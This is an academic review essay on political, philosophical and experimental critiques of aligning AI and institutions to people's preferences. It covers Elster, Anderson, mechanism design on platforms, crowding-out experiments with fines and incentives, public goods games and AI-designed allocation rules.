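These critics all think that preferences describe people's values incompletely. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to the preferences themselves. They argue that people's preferences often lead societies into corruption, extreme inequality or collapse, even when those preferences are coherent, sincere and acceptable by local standards. If they are right, a more accurate picture of what people value would make an AI system better at helping them cause harm.

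Expected utility theory does not rule out bad preferences. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it concerns how to pursue one's preferences, not which preferences are worth having. An official who wants to sell permits to the highest bidder, and does so consistently, can satisfy all of the theory's axioms.

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards for AI systems that no one's preferences can override. A system should aim at competence, which they define by results in the world rather than users' approval, and should pursue it only within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. These limits are constraints, so a system may not give up a little honesty to be much more useful. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If it cannot help without breaking a constraint, it should refuse. As long as a system meets these standards, people's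 differing values may guide it.

They also reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remedy. If the people negotiating the standards for an AI system all regard bribery as normal, they may agree to permit it, and the procedure will have legitimised it.

The bribery example is weaker evidence against preferences than it looks. Where bribes are common, many people pay them because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody did. Like the two people tempted to break a promise, they have bad incentives even though their preferences over whole systems are fine. Kazeev and Phan need cases in which people would still want the harmful arrangement if they could choose it for everyone. Slavery is one such case, but the historical works on collapse and exploitation that they cite mix both kinds of case.

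Kazeev and Phan's best evidence comes from AI training, where raters tend to reward answers that agree with them over answers that correct them, even though the same people say they want AI to be accurate and honest. They rely on this when they defend the floor against the charge that it imposes alien standards, describing the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That is a considered preference of the kind that laundering is meant to find, so their argument counts more against using raw approval as a target than against preferences as such. Like anyone who proposes laundering preferences, they must also explain who decides which reflections count, and with what authority over the people who disagree.

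## Objections from political theory and the sociology of technology

Political theorists call a decision legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept it, even if they would have decided otherwise. Suppose a school board has to close one of two schools. An AI system estimates every resident's utility for each option and recommends closing the east school, because that gives the higher total. Even if every estimate is right, many political theorists think the higher total does not give parents at the east school a good enough reason to accept the loss.

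### Markets and forums

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, traces the problem to a confusion between shopping and politics. A shopper choosing a coat mostly affects herself, so nobody needs to ask her why she chose it. A resident who supports closing the east school is choosing for other people's children, and their parents may object if her preference comes from spite, even if it is sincere.

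Elster also worries that people's preferences depend on what they can get. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Suppose a city has 100 permits to use a lake. It has always kept north-side residents out, and they have learned not to want a permit, so they rate one at 3 out of 10. South-side residents rate one at 8. If the city maximises total utility, it gives every permit to south-side residents and continues to exclude north-side residents because past exclusion lowered their ratings.

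The north-siders' preferences are defective because of how they formed, while spiteful preferences are defective because of their content. A preference can have one defect without the other, since people can pick up decent preferences by conforming and arrive at spiteful ones independently. A ranking of preferences doesn't show either defect. Elster admits that he cannot say exactly what makes a preference autonomous, and relies on examples of bad causes, such as conformity and an obsession with novelty.

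Utility models can still predict what shoppers and voters will do. Elster objects to using unexamined preferences as the standard for political decisions, and his objection gets stronger the more a choice affects other people. A chatbot user who wants a soup recipe is like a shopper, because the choice mainly affects that user. The objection is stronger when a user wants fifty fake restaurant reviews, which could mislead other people.

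### Reasons that other people can accept

Deliberative democrats want citizens to exchange arguments before they vote. The philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in 1989 that outcomes are legitimate only if free and equal people could reach a reasoned agreement on them. John Rawls thought citizens should justify basic political decisions with reasons that others can accept without sharing their religion or philosophy. By this standard, a school board member could argue that the east school's roof is unsafe, but not that its pupils belong to the wrong church.

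Elster explains how, in Jürgen Habermas's theory, argument is supposed to change preferences. In a public debate, people can't defend a plan just by saying that it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. After doing this for long enough, they come to care about the common good. This last step is a psychological prediction, and it may be false. If it is true, debate can help people whom a vote leaves out. Adding up residents' existing preferences might stop them from dumping rubbish in each other's gardens, but not from leaving it for future generations.

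Schuster and Kilov apply this demand for reasons to AI in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They would focus less on involving people in training and more on making AI systems accountable to the people their decisions affect. They model this accountability on that of unelected officials. People have good reason to accept controversial decisions by public health officials, for example, if the officials are indirectly overseen by democratic bodies and can give reasonable justifications. People can also contest a decision more easily when they are given reasons for it. Parents who are told that the roof is unsafe can commission their own survey, but they can do little to contest a utility total.

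A utilitarian can reply that "we counted everyone's interests equally" is a public reason. This is a fair reply, so the demand for reasons does not rule out adding up utilities. But someone still has to defend the choice of utilities and weights to the people who lose out.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that theorists should look for fair principles for AI, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. He and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), where they criticise two popular goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system deals with several parties, or comes with a justification to the people affected.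 They propose that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes competing claims among the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter that blames a tenant for damage she did not cause. An assistant that follows his intentions would write it, but one that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless needs some way to rank those goals, because they conflict. A fair process might produce the principle that an assistant may argue its user's case forcefully but may not invent evidence. This would also protect the landlord from a refusal when his claim is sound. Principles can also vary with the practice and local customs.

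Under this proposal, preference satisfaction is the wrong target, but preferences still have a role in choosing principles. In an earlier paper, Gabriel considers social choice theory as one way to find fair principles. Another is to ask which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse their choice on reflection.

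Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil of ignorance would maximise average utility. Suppose one principle gives four people utilities of 40, 30, 20 and 6, and another gives them 34, 26, 18 and 14. The averages are 24 and 23, so Harsanyi's chooser picks the first, although the worst-off person does much better under the second. Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness, rather than attitudes to risk, explained why people chose principles like the second. This counts against the possible defence of expected utility that these people are just insuring themselves against bad luck.

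People may disagree about which procedure is fair as deeply as they disagree about principles. The veil of ignorance experiments show that a procedure can change what people choose, but a user who does badly under the resulting principles may still deny that the procedure has any authority over her.

### Different ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raises a more fundamental objection than the one about legitimacy. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use tools, appreciate paintings, respect strangers and love their children. Each way of valuing has its own standards of appropriate behaviour. A guest who offers the host €50 after a dinner party has treated hospitality as a service, and offering €100 would not correct the mistake.

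Anderson thinks markets suit goods that people properly value by using them. Markets respond to what people want and can pay for, regardless of why they want it. An unhappy customer can leave, but she has no say in how the business is run. Democratic institutions are supposed to give people a say and to respond to their reasons.

One practice Anderson criticises is using wages to put a price on safety. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra €700 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. On average one more of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra €7 million, so an economist may value preventing a death at €7 million. Anderson objects that a worker may take the job because she has a family to support, so her choice does not show how much she thinks a government should spend to protect her life.

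Economists reply that governments cannot avoid the trade-off, because their spending decisions imply a price for a life even when officials refuse to set one. If a city spends €50 million per life saved on one programme and €2 million on another, it could save more lives by moving money to the second.

Of the political objections, Anderson's most directly challenges utility models themselves, because she denies that a single scale can represent what people care about. Designers can meet part of her objection with constraints. The economist Alvin Roth, who helped to design kidney exchanges, has argued that market designers must take people's repugnance at some transactions seriously. The exchanges let patients with incompatible donors swap donors without paying for organs. But the ban on payment comes from outside the matching algorithm, and an AI system given only the ban could not determine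 whether it also covers compensating a donor for lost wages. It would also need information about why people object to selling kidneys.

### The gap between mechanisms and justice

Zoë Hitzig's *The normative gap* (2019) examines how economists turn a dispute about justice into a design problem. Her case is Boston, where economists helped redesign the algorithm that assigns children to public schools. Under the old algorithm, a family that listed a popular school first and wasn't admitted could find its second choice already full, so well-informed parents listed a safer school first. The new algorithm, adopted in 2005, gives families no reason to misreport their rankings, which helps parents who don't know how to rank schools strategically.

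Hitzig draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which describes just institutions under favourable conditions, and non-ideal theory, which deals with societies that already contain serious injustice. She argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice where conditions are far from ideal. Suppose a city has 100 places at good schools, all in its richer half, and gives priority to children who live nearby. Even if every family reports its school preferences honestly and the algorithm respects every priority, all 100 places may go to richer families.

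Policymakers may have wanted to reduce inequality, while the designers' criteria took the schools and priorities as given. Hitzig calls the difference a normative gap. She worries that it makes policies harder to criticise, because parents who complain about unequal schools may get an answer about the algorithm's properties.

This objection is mainly about how people use the model. The same algorithm could reserve half the places for poorer families, and families could still rank schools honestly without hurting their chances. A school board can reject the design, as San Francisco's did when it voted to replace a choice system that economists had helped create. The theorems do not determine which priorities are just, and designers cause trouble when they call a system fair without saying that they left this question to someone else.

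### What preferences protect

Defenders of preferences can answer the political theorists that people who agree on what to do may never agree on why. A Catholic and a socialist might both vote to repair a school's roof, but they would not reach a decision if they had to agree on their reasons first. Markets need even less agreement, since a buyer and a seller need only agree on a price.

Elster accepts that voting is indispensable. Discussions have to end, often soonest on the most important issues, and if people still disagree they need a way to count votes. He also describes how discussion can go wrong:

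- The people with the time and confidence to take part are disproportionately privileged, and some of them want power.
- Groups can reinforce their members' biases, while separate individual errors may partly cancel out.
- People may agree because they follow the majority, so a unanimous decision can deserve less trust than one with a dissenting minority.
- People tend to believe theories that make their own interests look like the common good. Elster's example is the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration.

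Landwehr, in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, adds that deliberative theorists tend to treat preferences as if they were beliefs, and so neglect stable interests. For example, a landlord and a tenant can understand each other and still want different rents.

Respecting people's preferences also protects them from officials who claim to know what is good for them. Elster acknowledges that any institution that filters out bad preferences could be taken over by people who want power. He replies that public discussion can change preferences without censoring them. However, officials can still ignore what people say in a discussion, and a vote may prevent that.

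These replies make a good case for counting preferences, but doing so protects residents only if they express their preferences themselves. If an AI system infers residents' utilities from their behaviour and a city acts on its estimates, officials can again claim to know better than residents what residents want. A resident who votes against a plan knows how she voted and can demand a recount, but she has no comparable way to check an estimate of her utility.

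### Models that change what they describe

Sociologists study what happens once an institution adopts a model. In 1998 Michel Callon argued that economics helps to create the markets it describes, an effect known as performativity. One of his examples came from Marie-France Garcia-Parpet's study of a strawberry auction in the Sologne region of France. Growers had long sold to brokers they knew personally. In the early 1980s an adviser trained in economics helped them set up an auction with an electronic price display and no personal bargaining. Buyers and sellers then behaved much like textbook traders, because the new arrangement allowed little else.

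Donald MacKenzie's best-known case concerns stock options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for what an option should cost. Traders in Chicago carried sheets of prices based on it. They bought options priced below the formula's value and sold those priced above it, which pushed market prices towards the formula's. But since the crash of October 1987, options that pay out in a crash have cost more than the formula implies.

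The formula's fit to prices could have improved for other reasons. Trading became cheaper and faster, which brought it closer to what the formula assumes, and traders may have been learning the correct price. The change after 1987 makes it less likely that the formula had been correct all along.

Performativity weakens one kind of evidence for utility models. If people behave like utility maximisers in an institution built for utility maximisers, it doesn't follow that they behaved this way before or will do so elsewhere. The model may still be good for running that institution. The same caution applies to rival models. If a town requires residents to give reasons before they vote, the fact that they give reasons doesn't show that they would do so without the requirement.

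### What designers leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticise computer scientists who treat fairness as a property of an algorithm, separate from the people and institutions around it. The paper names five traps, illustrated here with software that advises a housing court on which tenants are likely to pay their rent.

| Trap | What the designers miss | Example |
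|---|---|---|
| Framing | The rest of the system | Judges follow the software's advice for some tenants and ignore it for others |
| Portability | Differences between settings | The court bought software built for a city with different tenancy laws |
| Formalism | Meanings that a formula cannot capture | Error rates are equal across groups, but tenants also expect a hearing |
| Ripple effect | Changes in people's behaviour | Judges question landlords less closely because they have a score |
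| Solutionism | Remedies that need no new technology | Free legal advice would prevent more evictions |

The textbook chapter *Science and Technology Studies* adds that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. Suppose applicants for public housing must pass two checks, and each check passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both checks, but every woman who passes one fails the other, half the men and none of the women get housing.

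Only the formalism trap is an objection to formal models as such, including utility functions. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is partly procedural and its meaning always contestable, so no formula settles it. Designers can fall into the other traps whatever method they use. For example, a constitution written for a chatbot could fail badly if a court adopted it. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) make a similar sociotechnical critique of RLHF in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, which covers written goals as well as raters' comparisons.

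Designers can respond by including more of the surrounding system in their model, but they cannot include all of it. A model of the court that includes judges, landlords and legal aid is more realistic than one that includes only tenants, but it also needs more data and is harder to test.

### Who sets the objective on a platform

*Design choices* (Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, 2021) examines mechanism design in online advertising and gig work, where the designer is a company with its own interests and a great deal of data about the participants. The usual argument for mechanism design assumes instead that the designer serves the public and does not know what people want. The economist Eric Maskin's Nobel lecture, for instance, describes a government choosing public goods without knowing citizens' preferences.

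Google's search advertising shows how a company can depart from the theory. Google adopted the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose the top slot on a page brings an advertiser 10 clicks and the second slot 9, and a click is worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 2 to Chloe. If everyone bids honestly, Ana wins the top slot, pays 8 per click and gains 2 on each of 10 clicks, or 20 in total. If she bids 7 instead, she gets the second slot, pays 2 per click and gains 8 on each of 9 clicks, or 72 in total.

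The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction removes this reason to lie by charging each winner the value that the others lose because she takes part. Without Ana, Ben would get 8 × 10 = 80 from the top slot and Chloe 2 × 9 = 18 from the second. With Ana in the top slot, Ben gets 72 and Chloe nothing. Ana therefore pays 98 − 72 = 26 and gains 74. She would gain only 72 if she dropped to the second slot.

Viljoen and colleagues conclude too quickly that Google's format serves different commitments from those that justified the original theory. Google's format is easier to explain to advertisers, and the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz proved that it has an equilibrium with the same slots and payments as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly. Facebook uses a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction to place ads in a feed that it designs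 to maximise engagement, so an auction that encourages honest bids can still serve an objective that users would reject.

Their argument about information is stronger. In the earlier painting auction, Ana gained 3 by honestly bidding 10 against Ben's 7. Suppose the seller auctions an identical painting tomorrow and sets a minimum price 0.5 below whatever Ana bids today. If she bids 10 today, she pays 7 today and 9.5 tomorrow, and gains 3.5 in total. If she bids 7.5 today, she pays 7 both times and gains 6. Honest bidding is no longer her best strategy, because the seller uses what she reveals against her.

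Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that buyers in most Google search auctions pay the minimum price, which suggests that Google has learned to set that price between the two highest bids. In display advertising, Google ran the leading exchange while also acting for buyers and sellers. In April 2025 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software that publishers use to sell ad space.

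Ride-hailing companies have a similar advantage over drivers. If they ordered drivers to go to particular places, the law might treat the drivers as employees, so they adjust fares and the information drivers see instead. Some studies suggest that surge prices reflect the company's predictions, or its attempts to move drivers around, more than current demand. The companies don't need a theory of why drivers respond, because they can try many designs and keep whatever works. Viljoen and colleagues argue that this abandons the respect for people's own choices that was supposed to justify mechanism design.

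Their case studies show how platforms can exploit participants, but do not measure how much drivers or advertisers lose overall. They also do not count against utility models themselves, since a utility model predicts how Ana will respond to the seller's trick. The problem is that the company chooses the objective and holds the data. Viljoen and colleagues also argue that the discipline has long served powerful clients. They cite historians who found that telecommunications companies lobbied for favourable rules in the US government's 1994 auction of radio spectrum. But governments can use the same tools against platforms. Staab, Sieron and Piétron treat the European Union's regulation of platforms as part of a contest over how to design markets.

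### The designers' answer

In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Roth compared market design to building bridges. A simple theory of beams is essential, but an engineer also has to know about soil, wind and metal fatigue. Roth helped redesign the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. In theory, couples looking for two jobs could make a stable matching impossible, but the designers ran computations on data from earlier years and found that this almost never happened.

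This is a good answer to the charge that designers trust simple models too much, but it does not settle who should choose the goal, and a well-designed system can still be built for the wrong one.

Researchers in a movement called mechanism design for social good, which Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner helped to found, apply the same methods to different goals, in areas such as housing, health care and poverty. Suppose a city has one grant to prevent evictions, which would reduce one family's risk of eviction from 90% to 80% or another's from 30% to 5%. Giving it to the second family lowers the expected number of evictions from 1.2 to 0.95, compared with 1.1 if the first family receives it. The first family, however, is worse off to begin with. The calculation makes clear that the city must choose between preventing the most evictions and helping those at greatest risk, but it does not settle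 which to choose.

Abebe and colleagues argued in 2020 that formal models can help social change because a designer has to state goals that officials might otherwise leave vague. Tenants can then object to the goal, or argue that the city should control rents instead. This answers some of Hitzig's worry if the people affected can see the objective and have some power to change it. Tenants have some power over a city's objective because they can vote out the council, but drivers have no vote on what a ride-hailing company's algorithm maximises.

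## Experiments on how people respond to incentives and rules

A city council that has chosen a goal still has to predict how residents will respond to a new rule. If a fine raises the cost of an act and changes nothing else, fewer people should do it. In 1998 two economists tested this prediction on parents who were late to collect their children.

### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without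 explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The fine was small, at 10 shekels, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking ticket cost 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

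"A Fine Is a Price" gives two main explanations for why parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, and concludes that its data cannot rule out either. The first is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalties for lateness. The contract did not say what would happen to late parents, who may have feared that the owner would eventually expel their child. The small fine led them to believe that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after it was removed. This could happen even if parents were perfectly selfish. The second explanation is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, this explanation must also assume that people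 keep treating something as a commodity when its price falls to zero.

The experiment therefore refutes the forecast of a designer who assumes that a fine changes only costs, but it does not refute utility models in general. In a better test, parents would know from the beginning that repeated lateness leads to expulsion. They would then learn nothing about the owner from a fine, so lateness should fall if the information account is right, but could still rise if the fine turns a favour into a purchase.

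*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town introduced all of this together, so we cannot tell from comparing two years which part mattered. Lateness was also rarer before the fine than in the six Haifa centres, at 0.6% of pick-ups compared with nearly 5%.

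Online survey respondents who imagined themselves in the Haifa parents' position also said a fine would make them more punctual, though people may not predict their own behaviour well. The Haifa result shows that a small, unexplained fine can increase lateness, but it is a poor guide to the effects of fines in general.

### How often incentives weaken moral motives

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviews 50 experiments, with over 26,000 participants from 36 countries, that tested whether incentives change moral motives. Incentives strengthened social motives in 31% of the studies and weakened them in most of the others.

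An incentive can weaken moral motives and still appear to succeed. In one experiment, 192 German students chose how much to contribute to a joint project. A student who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units, but the average was 37. A large bonus for the top contributor raised the selfish choice to 50 and the average to 53, so the amount students gave beyond the selfish choice fell from 12 units to 3. An evaluator who compared only the two averages would call the bonus a success and miss this drop in generosity.

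Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sort the cases of crowding out by four explanations. The shares overlap because some experiments fit more than one.

- **Bad news about the person who sets the incentive (29%).** In a trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little. The third who declined to do so earned 50% more than those who made the threat.
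- **Framing (49%).** An incentive suggests that the situation calls for calculation and that moral considerations don't apply.
- **Control (25%).** People resent losing their autonomy. Children under two readily helped an adult to reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after they had received a toy as a reward.
- **Learning (18%).** The effect outlasts the incentive. Students who had experienced one incentive scheme contributed 26% less after it ended than students who had never experienced it.

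A model with fixed preferences can explain the trust game results, because the threat may change what a trustee believes about the investor. It has more difficulty explaining the results with toddlers and toys.

Incentives can also draw attention to a shared obligation. Colombian villagers played a game about harvesting a common resource. With no fine, they took 44% less than selfish players would have, and with a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine made almost no difference, so the fine seems to have worked more as a reminder than as a cost. Who imposes a penalty also matters. In an experiment with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty had no significant effect when the experimenter imposed it, but compliance improved greatly when the students adopted it by referendum.

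These shares don't show how often incentives backfire in everyday life, because nearly all the games involve sharing or cooperation, where people have moral motives that incentives could weaken. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that the experiments reveal little about how people behave when shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

Later studies disagree about how common crowding out is. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments on employment-like relationships, in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives ended. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reports a field experiment with students who collected for charity. It found that low pay brought in fewer donations than no pay, and that non-monetary incentives brought in more.

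Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments involving 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users. Payments increased conservation, and on average people did not conserve less once the payments stopped. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* likewise concludes that incentives often encourage people to help others, but may draw effort away from other good causes.

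Pay can also have little effect. A meta-analysis by Irsova corrects for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, and finds that financial incentives had zero or tiny effects on performance in field experiments and weak effects in the laboratory. This is a problem for the standard prediction whether or not moral motives are involved.

Open-source software is a useful case for testing whether money drives out enjoyment of work, because paid developers and volunteers work on the same projects. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of such projects and of related forms of online collaboration. People who were paid or wanted money enjoyed the work slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.21).

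This is weaker evidence against crowding out than it seems, because it compares different people at one time. Companies may hire the volunteers who most enjoy the work, and those people could still enjoy it more than most even if they enjoy it less than before they were hired. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend following the same contributors before and after pay begins.

Their results also show that surveys of people's intentions are a poor forecast of effort, which matters to designers who rely on self-reports. Intrinsic motives such as enjoyment and altruism had a correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with the work they did. For extrinsic motives such as money and reputation, the figures were 0.32 and 0.28. The difference between the two kinds of motive loses statistical significance in several of the robustness checks.

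### Paying to punish others

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared fund. Suppose four players have 20 coins each, and the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 coins. If one player keeps her coins while the others contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each coin she contributes returns only 0.4 to her, so a player who cares only about her own money contributes nothing.

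Some versions let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Selfish players would not do this in the final round, because punishment costs them money and can no longer influence anyone. Many people do punish, and economists long debated whether this leaves groups better off.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the public goods game under 360 sets of conditions with 7,100 people. They varied 14 features, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk, and ran each version with and without punishment. In the first wave, players contributed 73% of their coins without punishment and 80% with it. But punishment also destroys money, and average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything.

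The effect of punishment varied widely around that average. In a second wave, which tested 20 new versions of the game several times each, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate mattered more than three times as much for predicting the result as any other feature. The damage done by each coin spent on punishment hardly mattered, though economists might expect it to be crucial.

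The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict earnings with punishment in the second. It explained 53% of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, that of 500 laypeople explained 5%, and none of the 553 people beat the model. The model was a regression on the features of the game and made no assumptions about what players wanted, so a designer can predict behaviour under new rules without a utility function. But it needed data from hundreds of similar games. A court considering its first filing fee has no such data, but it could at least start with a utility model.

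All these players came from two online recruitment platforms. In an earlier experiment, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes review, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 places around the world play the same game. Players contributed more when punishment was possible, but in many countries they ended up poorer, partly because some players punished those who had contributed the most. This was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. In other experiments, generous players contributed less after being punished, which may help explain why such punishment does so much harm.

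### Adding concern for others to the utility function

The standard repair is to let people care about more than their own money. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known version in 1999. If player i earns xᵢ in a group of n people, her utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players j. The number α measures how much she dislikes being behind others, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. With both at 0, she cares only about money.

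In the game with 20 coins, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.7 contributes her coins if the other three contribute everything, and keeps them if the others contribute nothing. When all four contribute everything, each has 32 coins and her utility is 32. If she alone keeps her coins, she has 44, which is 20 more than each of the others, so her utility is 44 − 0.7 × 20 = 30. When the other three contribute nothing and she puts in her 20 coins, she gets back 8 while they have 28 each, so her utility is 8 − 1 × 20 = −12. If she also keeps her coins, her utility is 20.

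With just two extra numbers, the formula explains why many people cooperate only if others do, without assuming that their preferences change from one situation to the next. It also explains why people reject a very small share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing, and why contributors may punish a free rider if enough of them share the cost.

The inequity-aversion model cannot explain why people punish generous players. Suppose a free rider with 44 coins pays 1 to remove 3 from a contributor who has 24. The free rider becomes poorer and moves further ahead of the contributor, so his utility falls for any permitted values of α and β. He might be motivated by revenge or by dislike of people who make others look bad, but the formula includes neither motive.

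The formula also gives no direct role to words and framing, because it depends only on earnings. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report an experiment in which 140 American and French students could send each other disapproval points that cost the recipient nothing. Contributions rose about as much as they did with fines. In another experiment, 210 Italian students contributed more when the instructions stated an obligation to contribute, although nobody enforced it. A weak financial incentive strengthened this effect. A stronger incentive did not raise contributions further, and it had no effect without the stated obligation.

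Alsobay and colleagues found that how well punishment worked also depended on whether the coins started in the players' own accounts or in the shared fund, even though the two versions are equivalent in money. Starting the coins in the fund made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, but less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing.

A defender of the formula can reply that the game has several equilibria, and that words help players settle on one. If enough players dislike earning more than others, full contribution and zero contribution can both be stable, and everyone may learn from a stated obligation which to expect. This is a fair reply, but the modeller then needs to know what was said and how players understood it.

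Another option is to subtract a penalty from a person's utility when they break the group's norm, like the penalty for breaking a vase that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed for robots. This could account for disapproval and obligations. But the students in 16 places faced identical payoffs, and their treatment of generous players varied greatly from place to place. A modeller who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted what each group would punish.

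### Rules designed by a trained system

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used an AI system to search for rules for these games. In "Democratic AI" (2022), people with unequal amounts of money played a public goods game, and the system, trained to win players' votes, decided how to divide the proceeds. Its rule compensated players who had started with less and sanctioned free riders, and it won a majority of votes against rules that people had designed.

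Later work applied this approach to harder games and a different goal. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studied a common pool that players could exhaust. Groups of four started with a pool of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, a manager allocated units to the players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could not exceed 200, and if it reached zero it could not recover.

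Simple rules did badly. Under equal shares, free riders lost nothing, and only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still receiving units. A proportional rule based each player's share on what they had returned in the previous round, so anyone who returned nothing received nothing and could never rejoin. Under this rule, 60% of games survived, but none with all four players.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI manager on these simulated players to maximise everyone's total earnings. With real people, the manager produced about 150% more than the proportional rule, with less inequality. It was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then offered her a generous amount to draw her back in.

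Koster and colleagues condensed this policy into a formula that they could explain to players:

share = w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (proportional share), with w = (pool / 200)²².

When the pool is full, w is 1 and every player gets the same amount. When it holds 190 units, w is about 0.32, so a player who returned nothing in the last round gets 0.32 × 190 / 4, or about 15 units. At 150 units, w is about 0.002, so the same player gets almost nothing.

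In a direct comparison, players earned somewhat more in total under an AI manager retrained to maximise total earnings than under this formula, but the formula left them more equal. Players clearly preferred the formula. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and would rather have played under it again. The 2022 system was instead trained to win votes, which could reward a rule that is popular but wasteful. The researchers chose the goal in both cases, and the training did not show which goal was better.

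The simulated players closely predicted the results with real people, even for the formula, which was not in their training data. Like the regression on punishment games, they did this without a theory of what people want. However, the formula only mixes equal and proportional shares, and the networks had learned from many such mixtures. They might not predict behaviour as well if players could elect the manager.

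Koster and colleagues did not let players talk to each other, vote on the rule or punish anyone, because they wanted to test whether allocation alone could sustain the pool. Since communication mattered most in the punishment games, an AI manager may add much less in groups that can already talk. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks in which every participant has a local pool. Its planner also works only through allocation.

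### From short games to lasting institutions

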